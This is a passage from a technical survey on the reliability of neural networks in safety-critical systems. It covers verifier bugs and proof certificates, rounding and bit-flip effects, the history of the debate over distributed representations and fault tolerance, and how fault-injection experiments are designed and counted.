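Murray also offers a certifier that calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires a correspondingly larger gap. It rejected every known false certificate and lost few genuine ones on five of six 32-bit networks, but on the colour-photograph network the share of certified images fell by 27 percentage points. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier and the device can compute exactly the same results.

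Verifying the program that the device runs would be more direct. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. If it reports a false counterexample, anyone can expose the error by running the network on that input. A false proof is harder to catch, because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with hidden flaws. The training pushes the network towards a wrong answer at one chosen input and right answers around it, so the quick searches that verifiers run first usually miss the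 flaw. The benchmark has 206 of these flaws in 26 small networks.

In tests, three of four verifiers reported proofs of false properties. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and another tool, NeuralSAT, both reported all nine properties as proved when they split the problem by units. The two tools share a software library for calculating bounds, and the library mishandled layers that average neighbouring values. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have revealed this common-cause failure. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported false proofs on 19 of 20 problems with small vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in its link to an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Kaulen and colleagues included a set of problems with hidden counterexamples in the 2025 competition.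 If a verifier reports a proof on one of these problems, it probably has a bug.

A stronger safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. In the worked example, the proof that y ≤ 2 had three cases. In the case where both units are active, a violation would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

y = z1 + z2, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1, y > 2

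Adding the three equations gives y = 2·x1. Doubling the condition x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, so y can't be above 2. The certificate for this case lists the multipliers, which are 1 for each equation and 2 for the condition x1 ≤ 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker repeats the additions for every case and confirms that the cases cover all possibilities. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

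*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the result is then only as reliable as the checker. Marabou's first checker used floating-point arithmetic, so it too was subject to rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic and proved that its core is correct, meaning that if it accepts a list of multipliers, the conditions have no solution. They proved only part of what is needed to guarantee the whole checker, and the new version handles large proofs less well.

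Certificates can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make them 37 to 82% smaller by removing facts that the proof doesn't need, which adds 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the central part of the verifier VERAPAK, which divides up the problem, always finishes and works correctly. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that analyse each piece.

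Certificates guard against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding on the device. An exact checker confirms a proof about the network's formula in real numbers, but the device runs an approximation of that formula.

### Conversion, compression and compilation

Developers rarely install a network exactly as they trained it. They usually export it to an exchange format such as ONNX and compile it for the target processor, and they may also store its weights with fewer bits. Any of these steps can change what the network computes, so a proof about the trained version may not apply to the installed one.

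According to Manino and colleagues, ONNX files do not specify enough of the implementation to determine how a device will round. In an experiment by Jia and Rinard, the number of false certificates for one network and the same 32 images ranged from 6 to 25, depending on which standard routine computed the network's convolutions (sums over small patches of the image). The routine that produced 25 is faster but makes larger rounding errors.

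Translating a property into a form that a verifier accepts can also change it. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a wide gap between the requirements that engineers can write formally and those that verifiers accept. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, encountered this gap with a drug-dosing controller. The verifier Marabou does not accept strict inequalities ("less than" rather than "at most"), and automatic translation would have altered the meaning of their requirement, so they had to rewrite the requirement.

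Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes an attempt to make conversion safer. The Safe ONNX working group, whose members include Airbus and Thales, is precisely defining a restricted version of the ONNX format. For each operator, such as matrix multiplication, the group writes a mathematical description and a more detailed description of an implementation. It proves that the implementation matches the mathematics, then generates code from the implementation description. It is also defining how operators combine into a network. Manufacturers could use the resulting reference program to test their own faster versions.

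This would give engineers an exact standard for judging whether a conversion preserved the network. But comparing a fast version with the reference program is still testing, and the two could differ on inputs that nobody tried. Where a verifier can handle the installed version, repeating the proof on that version is safer. Zhang and colleagues did this when they verified ACAS Xu networks with 8-bit weights.

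### Inputs between the certified ones

A robustness certificate covers one input and its close neighbours. Suppose a classifier has a single input x, and a verifier has proved that its answers are right within 0.1 of x = 0 and within 0.1 of x = 1. Three extra ReLU units can calculate

b(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

The function b is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, and is zero again from x = 0.6 upwards. Adding a large enough multiple of b to the score of a wrong class makes the network misclassify x = 0.5, but both certificates remain true. The same construction works in any gap between certified regions, however many inputs the developer certifies.

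The gaps are vast for images, because an image has thousands of pixel values and the certified changes are tiny. Even a change in lighting can take an image out of its certified neighbourhood, and Jia and Rinard used such changes to find images that were barely certifiable.

A system could instead certify each input as it arrives. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, at least for fairly small networks. That is fast enough for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. If the check failed, the system could switch to a fallback. A successful check would still show only that the answer is stable. The ACAS Xu proofs avoid gaps by covering whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, but this requires an exact description of the region, which camera tasks lack.

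### Weights that change

An ordinary proof treats the weights as constants. If a bit of a stored weight flips, the device runs a different network, which the proof doesn't cover. In the worked example, the weight that connects h1 to the output y is 1. Flipping a single bit in its 32-bit format can change it to 1.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is then 3, above the proved limit of 2.

Many other flips would leave the property true, but the original proof doesn't show which ones. A proof that covers damage has to account for the possible changes to the weights, as Zhang and colleagues did for flips within any single weight or bias. Even if only one bit can flip, an ACAS Xu network with 13,300 8-bit weights and biases has about 106,000 possible damaged versions.

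### From the network to the whole system

A property of a network is useful only if it makes the larger system safe. In the VerticalCAS proofs, for example, the same network met or missed its safety requirement depending on how the pilot responded. Vancomycert starts from the system's requirement and works back to a property the network must have.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Sirman and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to choose a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They require that the concentration never exceed a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

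They use a model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume. After a dose, the concentration it adds rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as K times the dose, where K depends on the patient. If c is the current concentration and f(c) is the dose the network chooses, the network needs to satisfy

c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe

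Marabou can check this because the condition is linear in the network's output. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, handles the behaviour over time:

1. When the controller chooses a dose, the concentration c is within the limit.
2. The doses are far enough apart for all earlier ones to have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only fall below c.
3. The new dose adds at most K·f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again.

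The proof covers an unlimited number of doses, whereas the control-loop tools in the previous section follow a system for a limited time. But it relies on Marabou's answer, which Rocq accepts as an axiom without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the result. It also relies on a simplified model of the patient. More accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments, and the proof keeps K fixed for each patient, although the drug can damage the kidneys that clear it from the blood.

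Another gap in *Vancomycert*'s definitions is that the total concentration includes only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the total. The same argument should work with that drug included, as long as its concentration is already falling. But a proof checker can't detect that a definition omits something that matters to the patient.

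The theorem also rules out only overdoses, so a network that always gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients but did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they aimed to demonstrate the method of proof.

### Checking every point of a table

If a complete table of the intended answers exists, developers can check the network against every entry. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that turns the aircraft and one that makes it climb or descend. Their design, called a Safety Net, first checks an extra table of corrected advisories and uses the network only if that table has no entry.

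| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the extra table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the source table at every grid point, and nobody has to trust a verifier or assume exact arithmetic to confirm this. The comparison must use the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer, because different rounding could change an advisory. Repeating it on that computer should be practical, since all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation.

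The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The system treats any state between them as the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The turning system's grid has 41 bearings, about one every 9 degrees around the circle. The comparison does not show that the nearest point's advisory is safe for an intruder between two bearings. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers used formal verifiers to check agreement over 304,000 boxes that filled a continuous region, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

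The memory saving is also less convincing than it first appears. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table for ACAS X that needs at least 4 GiB, but that table belongs to a much larger system. Their turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Since a Safety Net needs only one advisory per grid point, a plain table with one byte per point would be smaller than either of their systems, as the last row shows. They estimate that more compact storage would shrink the climbing and descending system to about 20 MiB, but half a byte can distinguish nine advisories, so the plain table could shrink to about 17 MiB.

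A network might still save memory for the full ACAS Xu, but this study doesn't test that. The full system would need about 1.2 billion grid points, instead of the 54,000 for each network here. The comparison also covers only the weights as they were when it ran, so a later bit flip could introduce wrong advisories that the extra table doesn't correct.

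## Why networks can survive the loss of individual weights

In the bit-flip checks on ACAS Xu networks described in the first section, damage to most individual weights was harmless. The usual explanation is that a network spreads each piece of information over many weights, so no single weight matters much. This is true under certain conditions, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

### Local and distributed representation

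*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if it uses one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each item, and each unit helps to represent many items.

A network might read three-letter words and switch on features of their meanings, such as "purrs" or "made of metal". In a local representation, it has one unit for "cat", one for "cot", and so on. If the "cat" unit fails, the network can't read "cat" at all, but it reads every other word as before.

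In the distributed version that Hinton and colleagues describe, each unit responds to a set of words and sends a signal to every feature that any word in the set has. Suppose the vocabulary is cat, cot, can and rat. One unit responds to words that begin with c, one to words with a in the middle, one to words that end in t, and three more to the remaining letters. "Cat" activates three units. The feature "purrs" receives three signals, while "made of metal", a feature of "can", receives two. If a feature switches on only when every active unit sends it a signal, "cat" switches on only its own features.

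If the unit for an initial c fails, "cat" activates only two units, and both also send signals to the features of "rat". The network then produces a mixture of the two meanings. It still reads the other three words correctly.

With more units, the effect of losing one becomes very small. Suppose that each word activates u units, each unit responds to w words, and a proportion p of all words have a certain feature. The probability that a word without this feature switches it on by mistake is

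f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the other w − 1 words in a unit's set has the feature. The mistake occurs only if this is true of all u units. For p = 0.1, w = 5 and u = 10, the probability is about 2 in 100,000, and losing one unit raises it to about 7 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the threshold for switching on a feature falls when fewer units are active. If a unit stays active but loses its connection to one feature, the threshold stays at ten signals while the feature receives only nine, so the feature stays off. A single lost connection can therefore remove a feature even though the representation is fully distributed. Lowering the threshold to nine signals fixes this, but it raises the probability of a mistake about twentyfold, to 46 in 100,000. Hinton and colleagues suggest adding units to offset the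 increase.

### The averaging argument

The same reasoning applies to any decision that depends on a sum. Suppose a decision needs a score above 0.5, and 1,000 connections contribute 0.001 each, for a total of 1. Losing one connection leaves 0.999, and losing a tenth of them leaves 0.9. The decision changes only once 500 are lost.

Now suppose one connection contributes 0.6 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.4. Losing the large one leaves a score of 0.4 and reverses the decision. The table compares these two networks with a third, in which large positive and negative contributions almost cancel. All three start with a score of 1.

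| Contributions | Score after losing the largest | Average score after losing a random 100 | Chance that losing a random 100 reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9 | None |
| One of 0.6, and 999 sharing 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 500 of 0.102, and 500 of −0.1 | 0.898 | 0.9 | About 38% |

The average score after random damage is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict how often the decision will be wrong. In the third network, no single connection determines the decision, but losing slightly more positive connections than negative ones is enough to reverse it.

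Small errors in many weights often do less harm than their number suggests, because they partly cancel. Suppose each of the 1,000 equal contributions independently rises or falls by 0.0005, half its value, with equal probability. For n errors of size e, the square of the total error averages n·e², because the products of different errors are as often negative as positive and average to zero. The typical total is therefore √n·e, or about 0.016 here. If all the errors are downward, the total is n·e, or 0.5, and the decision changes.

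Hinton and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how one set of weights can store many patterns. Training on a new pattern makes many small changes to the weights that all help that pattern, so their effects add up. For unrelated patterns, some of the changes help and others hinder, so the effects mostly cancel.

A single hardware fault can affect many connections at once. If a whole layer shares one scaling factor, a fault that reduces it shrinks every contribution from that layer. This is a common-cause failure, and extra connections don't protect against it.

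The margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, also differs from input to input. If only 501 of the 1,000 connections are active for an input, the score is 0.501, and losing any one of those 501 changes the decision. A network therefore has little protection near the boundary between two answers, however evenly it spreads its information.

### Early experiments with damaged networks

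Hinton and colleagues describe a network that learned to connect 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen sets of features, using 20 units in the middle. Before damage, it was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, or 1.4%. Typically the error rate rose slightly for several words, and no word was lost completely. A local network, with one unit per word, would lose one word in 20, or 5%, from the same damage.

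In 83 of the 140 errors, the damaged network produced exactly the features of a different word. The feature units influence one another and tend to settle into a familiar combination, so a slightly corrupted signal can produce all the features of the wrong word. Nothing in the output reveals the error, which makes this a small-scale example of silent data corruption.

Adding noise to every connection of the middle units had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned quickly and improved even on words that the researchers had left out of the retraining. This is good evidence that the words shared weights, because if each word had its own unit, repairing one would not have helped the others.

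Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tested a network called NETtalk, which reads seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. Its 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights make it somewhat larger than an ACAS Xu network. Its representation was partly distributed. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and most units took part in several spelling patterns, though one responded only to vowels.

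Changing every weight in one network by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect on accuracy, although the average size of a weight was only 0.8. As the changes grew larger, performance declined gradually and didn't collapse at once, a pattern researchers call graceful degradation.

The averaging argument helps explain the result. For each of the seven letters, only one input unit is active, so a hidden unit adds up seven weights and a bias. Eight errors of 0.5 could shift the sum by 4 if they all had the same sign, but random errors of up to 0.5 in either direction typically shift it by about 0.8.

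Sejnowski and Rosenberg conclude that no single link or unit in NETtalk is essential. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed all the weights slightly instead of removing them one at a time. Some weights had a size of about 2, so removing one would be about four times the largest change the experiment found harmless. They also measured the share of sounds the network got right, which would barely change if losing a weight ruined a few rare words.

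Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) studied what kinds of errors damage causes in a network that modelled deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with the disorder may read "river" as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the experiment in detail. The network learned 40 words in five categories, such as animals and foods, and represented their meanings with 68 features. It had about 3,300 connections, including those in a loop of "clean-up" units that pulled an approximate meaning towards that of a known word.

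Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each type of damage ten times at each level of severity. They counted an output as a response only if it was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all others. After damage to almost any part of the network, it made three kinds of error more often than expected by chance: it confused words that looked similar ("cat" read as "cot"), words with related meanings ("cat" read as "dog"), and words that were similar in both ways ("cat" read as "rat").

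The location of the damage mattered more than the amount. Removing all the connections from the feature units to the clean-up units (roughly 1,000 by the network's design, or almost a third of the total) left 40% of responses correct. Removing 30% of the connections from the letters to the next layer (about 84, or 2.5% of the total) left only 35% correct. Some information survived even when the network gave no clear response after this smaller loss, as its output was closest to the right category 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

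After damage to the connections from the clean-up units to the features, Hinton and Shallice's original network still read 75% of the food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A second network, which they trained from different random starting weights, did not show this pattern. Three versions of NETtalk trained from different starting points also had completely different weights, even though they grouped letters and sounds in much the same way. A list of the harmless weights in one network is therefore no guide to the harmless weights in a retrained one.

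How well a damaged network works depends on how the damage is spread as well as on the fraction of weights lost. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found that damage to both sides of a distributed network did far more harm than the same amount of damage to one side.

### Spare capacity

Many networks have more weights than they need. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed the smallest weights from the image classifier AlexNet and retrained the rest. This procedure, called pruning, cut its weights from 61 million to 6.7 million without reducing accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove about half of the weights before accuracy fell.

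Pruning is good evidence that a network has spare capacity, but weak evidence that it tolerates random damage. Han and colleagues chose small weights to remove, whereas a particle strike is as likely to hit a large weight as a small one. They also retrained the remaining weights to compensate for the lost ones, which an aircraft's computer with fixed weights can't do after a fault.

A network can have spare capacity without distributed representation, and vice versa. Suppose a network represents each of 20 words with its own unit and has 80 idle units. Pruning could remove all the idle units without harm, and the failure of a random unit would be harmless 80% of the time, but losing the "cat" unit would still remove "cat" from the network.

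A distributed code can also have no redundancy. Four units that are each on or off can represent 16 items, one for each possible pattern. Every unit helps to represent every item, so the code is thoroughly distributed. But if one unit sticks at "off", only eight patterns remain, and the network can no longer distinguish each item from one other. With seven units, the 16 patterns can be chosen so that any two differ in at least three places. If one unit is then wrong, the damaged pattern is still closer to the correct one than to any other. The three extra units provide this tolerance only because the code uses them to keep the patterns far enough apart.

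Idle weights can make a network look more tolerant of faults without making it safer. If 90% of a network's weights do nothing, 90% of single faults are harmless. Pruning the idle weights reduces that share to zero. But the pruned network needs only a tenth of the memory, so particles strike it a tenth as often, and the number of harmful hits per hour stays the same.

Dropout gives more direct evidence of tolerance. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a training method that switches off random units, often half of a hidden layer, each time the network processes a training example. This is meant to stop the network from memorising the examples. If one unit supplied 0.6 of a score and the rest shared 0.4, the network would give the wrong answer whenever that unit was off, and training would strengthen the others until the network could answer correctly without it.

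The success of dropout shows that networks can learn to work without many of their hidden units. It doesn't show that a network trained without dropout can do so, or that every decision would stay the same whichever units were lost. Dropout only switches units off, whereas a hardware fault can make a unit produce a large wrong value. A later section covers training for damage tolerance.

### The dispute over inherent tolerance

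By the late 1980s, some engineers took damage tolerance for granted. In *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, May and Hammerstrom (1988) stated as a fact that neural networks degrade gracefully when the hardware has faults. Others soon questioned this, including Bolt (1992), whose doctoral thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*, examined whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant.

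In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, a dissertation at the University of New Hampshire, Segee (1992) trained ordinary layered networks with one input and one output to reproduce a mathematical function, then removed single weights. Some weights had become critical during training, and losing just one of them could ruin the learned function.

These networks used sigmoid units, whose output rises from low to high as the input increases and then stays high. To produce a bump, for example, a network can add one sigmoid and subtract another that rises a little later. The two cancel beyond the bump. If the network loses the weight on the later sigmoid, the output stays too high for all larger inputs, not only near the bump.

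Segee also tested radial basis function networks, whose units respond most strongly near one particular input and less strongly further away. These networks were much more tolerant than sigmoid networks. Segee's explanation is that a network becomes fragile when the frequencies in its units' response curves differ from those in the function it has to learn. The result counts against equating wider distribution with greater tolerance, because each radial basis unit affects a smaller part of the input range than a sigmoid unit does.

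Reproducing a function is a demanding test, because any error in the sum appears in the output. A classifier's answer is only the class with the highest score, so small errors often leave it unchanged. This difference probably explains part of the gap between Segee's results and those for NETtalk, which picks the sound that best matches its output.

*Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) works out when a network masks an error. If one unit's activation is wrong by ε, each unit in the next layer receives an error of w·ε, where w is the weight connecting the two. How much this changes the receiving unit's output depends on where the unit is on its response curve. For the sigmoid that Piuri used, which runs from −1 to 1, an error that lowers the unit's summed input from 6 to 4 changes the output by only 0.03, while one that lowers it from 0 to −2 changes the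 output by 0.76.

Keeping a network's units on the flat parts of the curve can therefore make it more tolerant. Piuri notes that this requires longer training and more precise weights, and can't guarantee that every error stays within the flat part. ReLU, the function in the ACAS Xu networks, is flat only for negative sums. It removes an error if the sum stays below zero, but passes on any error in a positive sum at full size, however large.

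Piuri also asked whether a network could make up for a failed unit by changing the other weights. Suppose that a layer has H units and one fails. For each unit in the next layer, the other H − 1 must supply what the failed one used to contribute on each of P input patterns. That gives P equations with H − 1 unknown weight changes. They have an exact solution only if the failed unit's activation was the same weighted sum of the others' activations on every pattern. This is usually impossible if there are more patterns than remaining units, though a later layer may still hide the error that is left.

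In simulations with networks that sorted patterns into six classes, Piuri found that even single errors could have a considerable effect. Retraining the damaged networks reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The three-layer networks ranged from the smallest that could do the task to about twice that size, so they had little spare capacity compared with AlexNet. The results show that some networks do not tolerate damage, but they don't show how often large networks fail.

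In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, Phatak and Koren (1995) asked how much redundancy a network needs to survive every possible single fault, including one that forces a weight to an extreme value. They proved that at least three copies are necessary. For example, if a decision depends on a contribution of +1 and a fault turns it into −1, the decision reverses. With two copies, the fault leaves +1 and −1, which is a tie. With three, the sum is still +1.

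A network that relies on its own sums to outweigh a fault needs at least three copies, and Phatak and Koren found that it usually needed many more. For most networks, running three complete copies and taking a majority vote was a better way to get full protection. They also found that ordinary networks had good partial tolerance and degraded gracefully.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they used different standards. Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured average accuracy after random changes, while Phatak and Koren required correct behaviour after every possible single fault. A network can do well by the first standard and fail the second, as the ACAS Xu networks did. Flips in most of their weights were harmless, but in most checks, at least one weight or bias could still break the property.

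### When the distributed-coding argument works

A decision survives the loss of a known set of connections if their total contribution is smaller than the decision's margin. To rely on this for the loss of any single connection, an assessor needs to know that the largest contribution is smaller than the smallest margin among the inputs that matter. If many connections are lost at random, the decision also must not depend on large positive and negative contributions cancelling out.

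These conditions depend on the particular trained weights. Emmerson and Damper (1992), in *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons*, argue that any tolerance must depend strongly on the representations a network learns and how it distributes them. Ordinary training does not directly encourage an even distribution, because gradient descent reduces the error of the intact network, and a solution with one contribution of 0.6 can have the same error as one with a thousand equal contributions. Deodhare, in *Fault tolerance in feedforward neural networks using minimax optimization*, points out that tolerance depends on the training algorithm, and that networks trained by backpropagation are not always tolerant.

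The averaging argument works best for a lost connection, which can remove no more than it contributed. A corrupted connection can do much more harm. If one of the 1,000 contributions of 0.001 becomes −0.6, the score falls to about 0.4 and the decision changes. Some bit flips cause far larger changes, so the way a device stores its weights affects its tolerance of faults.

In a deep network, a damaged unit passes its error to many units in the next layer. The resulting errors share a cause, so they may not cancel out as independent errors would. Adding more weights doesn't remove this problem, and some large language models contain individual weights whose loss ruins their output.

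## Measuring damage tolerance by injecting faults

A network's tolerance of damage depends on its weights and on how the device stores them, so engineers have to measure it. The usual method is fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a weight, an activation or an instruction, run the network, and compare the result with that of an undamaged run. The measured tolerance depends heavily on which faults they imitate, where they introduce them, how many they try and what they count as harm.

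### Choosing the fault

A fault model specifies which kind of damage to imitate. Most studies flip one random bit, but the effect depends on what the bit is part of. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every input until the device reloads the weight. A flipped bit in an activation affects a single calculation, although later layers may pass the error on. A permanent defect, such as a memory cell stuck at 1, is harmless whenever the correct bit is 1, but reloading the weight doesn't repair it. Intermittent defects appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads.

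The tester also has to decide where to introduce the fault. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares injecting faults into the network's program, the processor's instructions and a simulation of the chip. A tester can also expose a real chip to a neutron beam.

| Level | What the tester corrupts | Speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weights and activations | Close to normal | Ignores memory addresses, scheduling and other work of the processor |
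| Instruction | Values that the processor's instructions use | Slower, but possible on current processors | Can't reach hidden parts such as buffers |
| Chip simulation | Registers and circuits of a simulated chip | Extremely slow | Needs the chip's design, which is usually secret for recent processors |
| Neutron beam | The whole real chip | Normal | Shows the outcome but not where the fault began |

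Fault-injection methods differ greatly in speed. LLMFI, a software tool for language models, adds only 10 to 15% to the running time. At the instruction level, summarising a single passage involved trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues tested just one question or passage from each dataset. Simulating the chip is slower still. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that one set of injections into a single matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years.

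### Classifying the outcome

Each run ends in one of three ways. If the output is the same as without the fault, the fault is masked. If the output is wrong and nothing signals an error, the result is silent data corruption. If the program stops or the computer hangs, the result is a crash, which engineers call a detected unrecoverable error.

Studies differ in which faults they count as masked and which as silent corruption. Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's tokens (words or pieces of words) as corruption, so replacing "big" with "large" would count. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues separate tolerable errors, which change a vision network's output scores, from critical ones, which change what it detects. Fault rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

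Some studies instead report the drop in accuracy on a standard test. This relates the damage to the task, but it can hide changes. A fault that turns a wrong answer into a right one cancels out a fault that does the reverse, and a model that already scores near chance can hardly get worse. Huang, Di and Li (2026) encountered the second problem in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. Their models did little better than chance on questions in languages such as Haitian Creole, so the injected faults had little measurable effect there.

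### How number formats decide the harm

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values,

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

where E is the whole number that the exponent bits represent. For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only 0.00000006.

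The same flip can have the opposite effect on a larger number. The top exponent bit of 3 is already 1, so flipping it turns the weight into almost exactly 0, and the network loses only what that weight contributed. Most trained weights are below 1, however, so the flip usually has the more dangerous effect of making the weight much larger. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) show that the effect also depends on the value in ResNet8, a small image classifier, where flipping a given bit barely affected accuracy for some ranges of activations and lowered it sharply for others.

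An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Flipping its top bit moves it by 128, half its range, as in the change from 85 to −43 in the first section. The other bits move it by 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the expected damage if each bit flips independently with a small probability p. The expected squared change in a B-bit integer is about

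p(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1)) = p(4^B − 1)/3

If each bit of an 8-bit integer flips independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 21,845p, and the top bit accounts for three quarters of it. In a floating-point number, flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by 2, 4, 16 and so on, up to 2^128, so a few rare flips account for almost all the expected damage.

Integer weights have their own weak point, the scaling factor that a whole layer shares. It is often a floating-point number, so flipping one of its bits can do great harm. Such a flip is rare. In a layer of 50 by 50 weights with 8 bits each, a 32-bit scaling factor and an 8-bit offset take up 40 of 20,040 bits, or 0.2%. A test with a few hundred random flips could easily miss all 40.

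Bacellar and colleagues tested several formats on small networks that recognise digits, clothing, spoken keywords and the sounds of faulty machines. They flipped each stored bit with a fixed probability and repeated each setting about 100 times. Networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights failed at around one flip per 100,000 bits. Even that low rate can disrupt a small network, because one with 256 hidden units that reads MNIST digits has about 200,000 weights, and on average about two of them will have a flipped top exponent bit. Networks whose weights were all +1 or −1 stayed usable up to about one flip per 1,000 bits.

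They also tested a network without arithmetic weights. Each of its units is a small lookup table that takes K yes-or-no inputs and stores a yes-or-no answer for each of the 2^K possible input patterns. The final layer counts votes for each class. One flipped bit reverses a unit's answer for a single pattern. This network lost 2% of its accuracy when 10% of its bits flipped, and 8% when 20% flipped. Conventional floating-point networks fell to chance accuracy when only 1% of their bits flipped.

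This is strong evidence that bounded errors help, but it doesn't separate the effect of lookup tables from other differences between the networks, such as depth and the number of connections per unit. Bacellar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such tables can replace a large vision network or language model end to end.

A more serious problem is that their comparison of wide and narrow networks doesn't control for the number of flips. At one flip per 100,000 bits, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on MNIST, while one with 64 units was hardly affected. They attribute this to errors adding up within wide layers. But the wide network has 16 times as many weights, so an average of eight weights per trial have their top exponent bit flipped, compared with 0.5 in the narrow network. The extra flips alone would explain much of the difference.

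### How many faults to inject

A small network may have few enough bits for a tester to try them all. Otherwise the tester draws a random sample and estimates the share q of faults that do harm. The number of injections needed for a margin of error e is

n = z²·q(1 − q) / e²

where z depends on the confidence and is 2.576 for 99%. Since q is unknown, testers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one percentage point,

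n = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600

Once the number of possible faults is large, it hardly affects how many injections are needed, so 16,600 are enough for a network with ten million bits or ten trillion.

This sample gives a good estimate of the average, but if only one bit in a billion is harmful, the chance that the sample includes it is 16,600 in a billion, or about 1 in 60,000. For a 99% chance of finding that bit, the tester would have to try 990 million different bits. Even if all 16,600 injections are harmless, the failure-free formula from the third section shows only that, at 95% confidence, up to 0.018% of faults could be harmful, or 180,000 bits in a memory of a billion. Finding the worst ones requires a deliberate search, which the next section describes.

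Testers often want a separate estimate for each layer and bit position, which multiplies the number of injections. Ten layers with 32-bit values would need 320 samples, totaling 5.3 million injections. Bires and colleagues need fewer injections because they work out how much flipping a bit changes each value, which doesn't require running the network. They then group values that change by similar amounts, inject more faults into the groups that are common or hard to predict, and weight the results by how often each group occurs.

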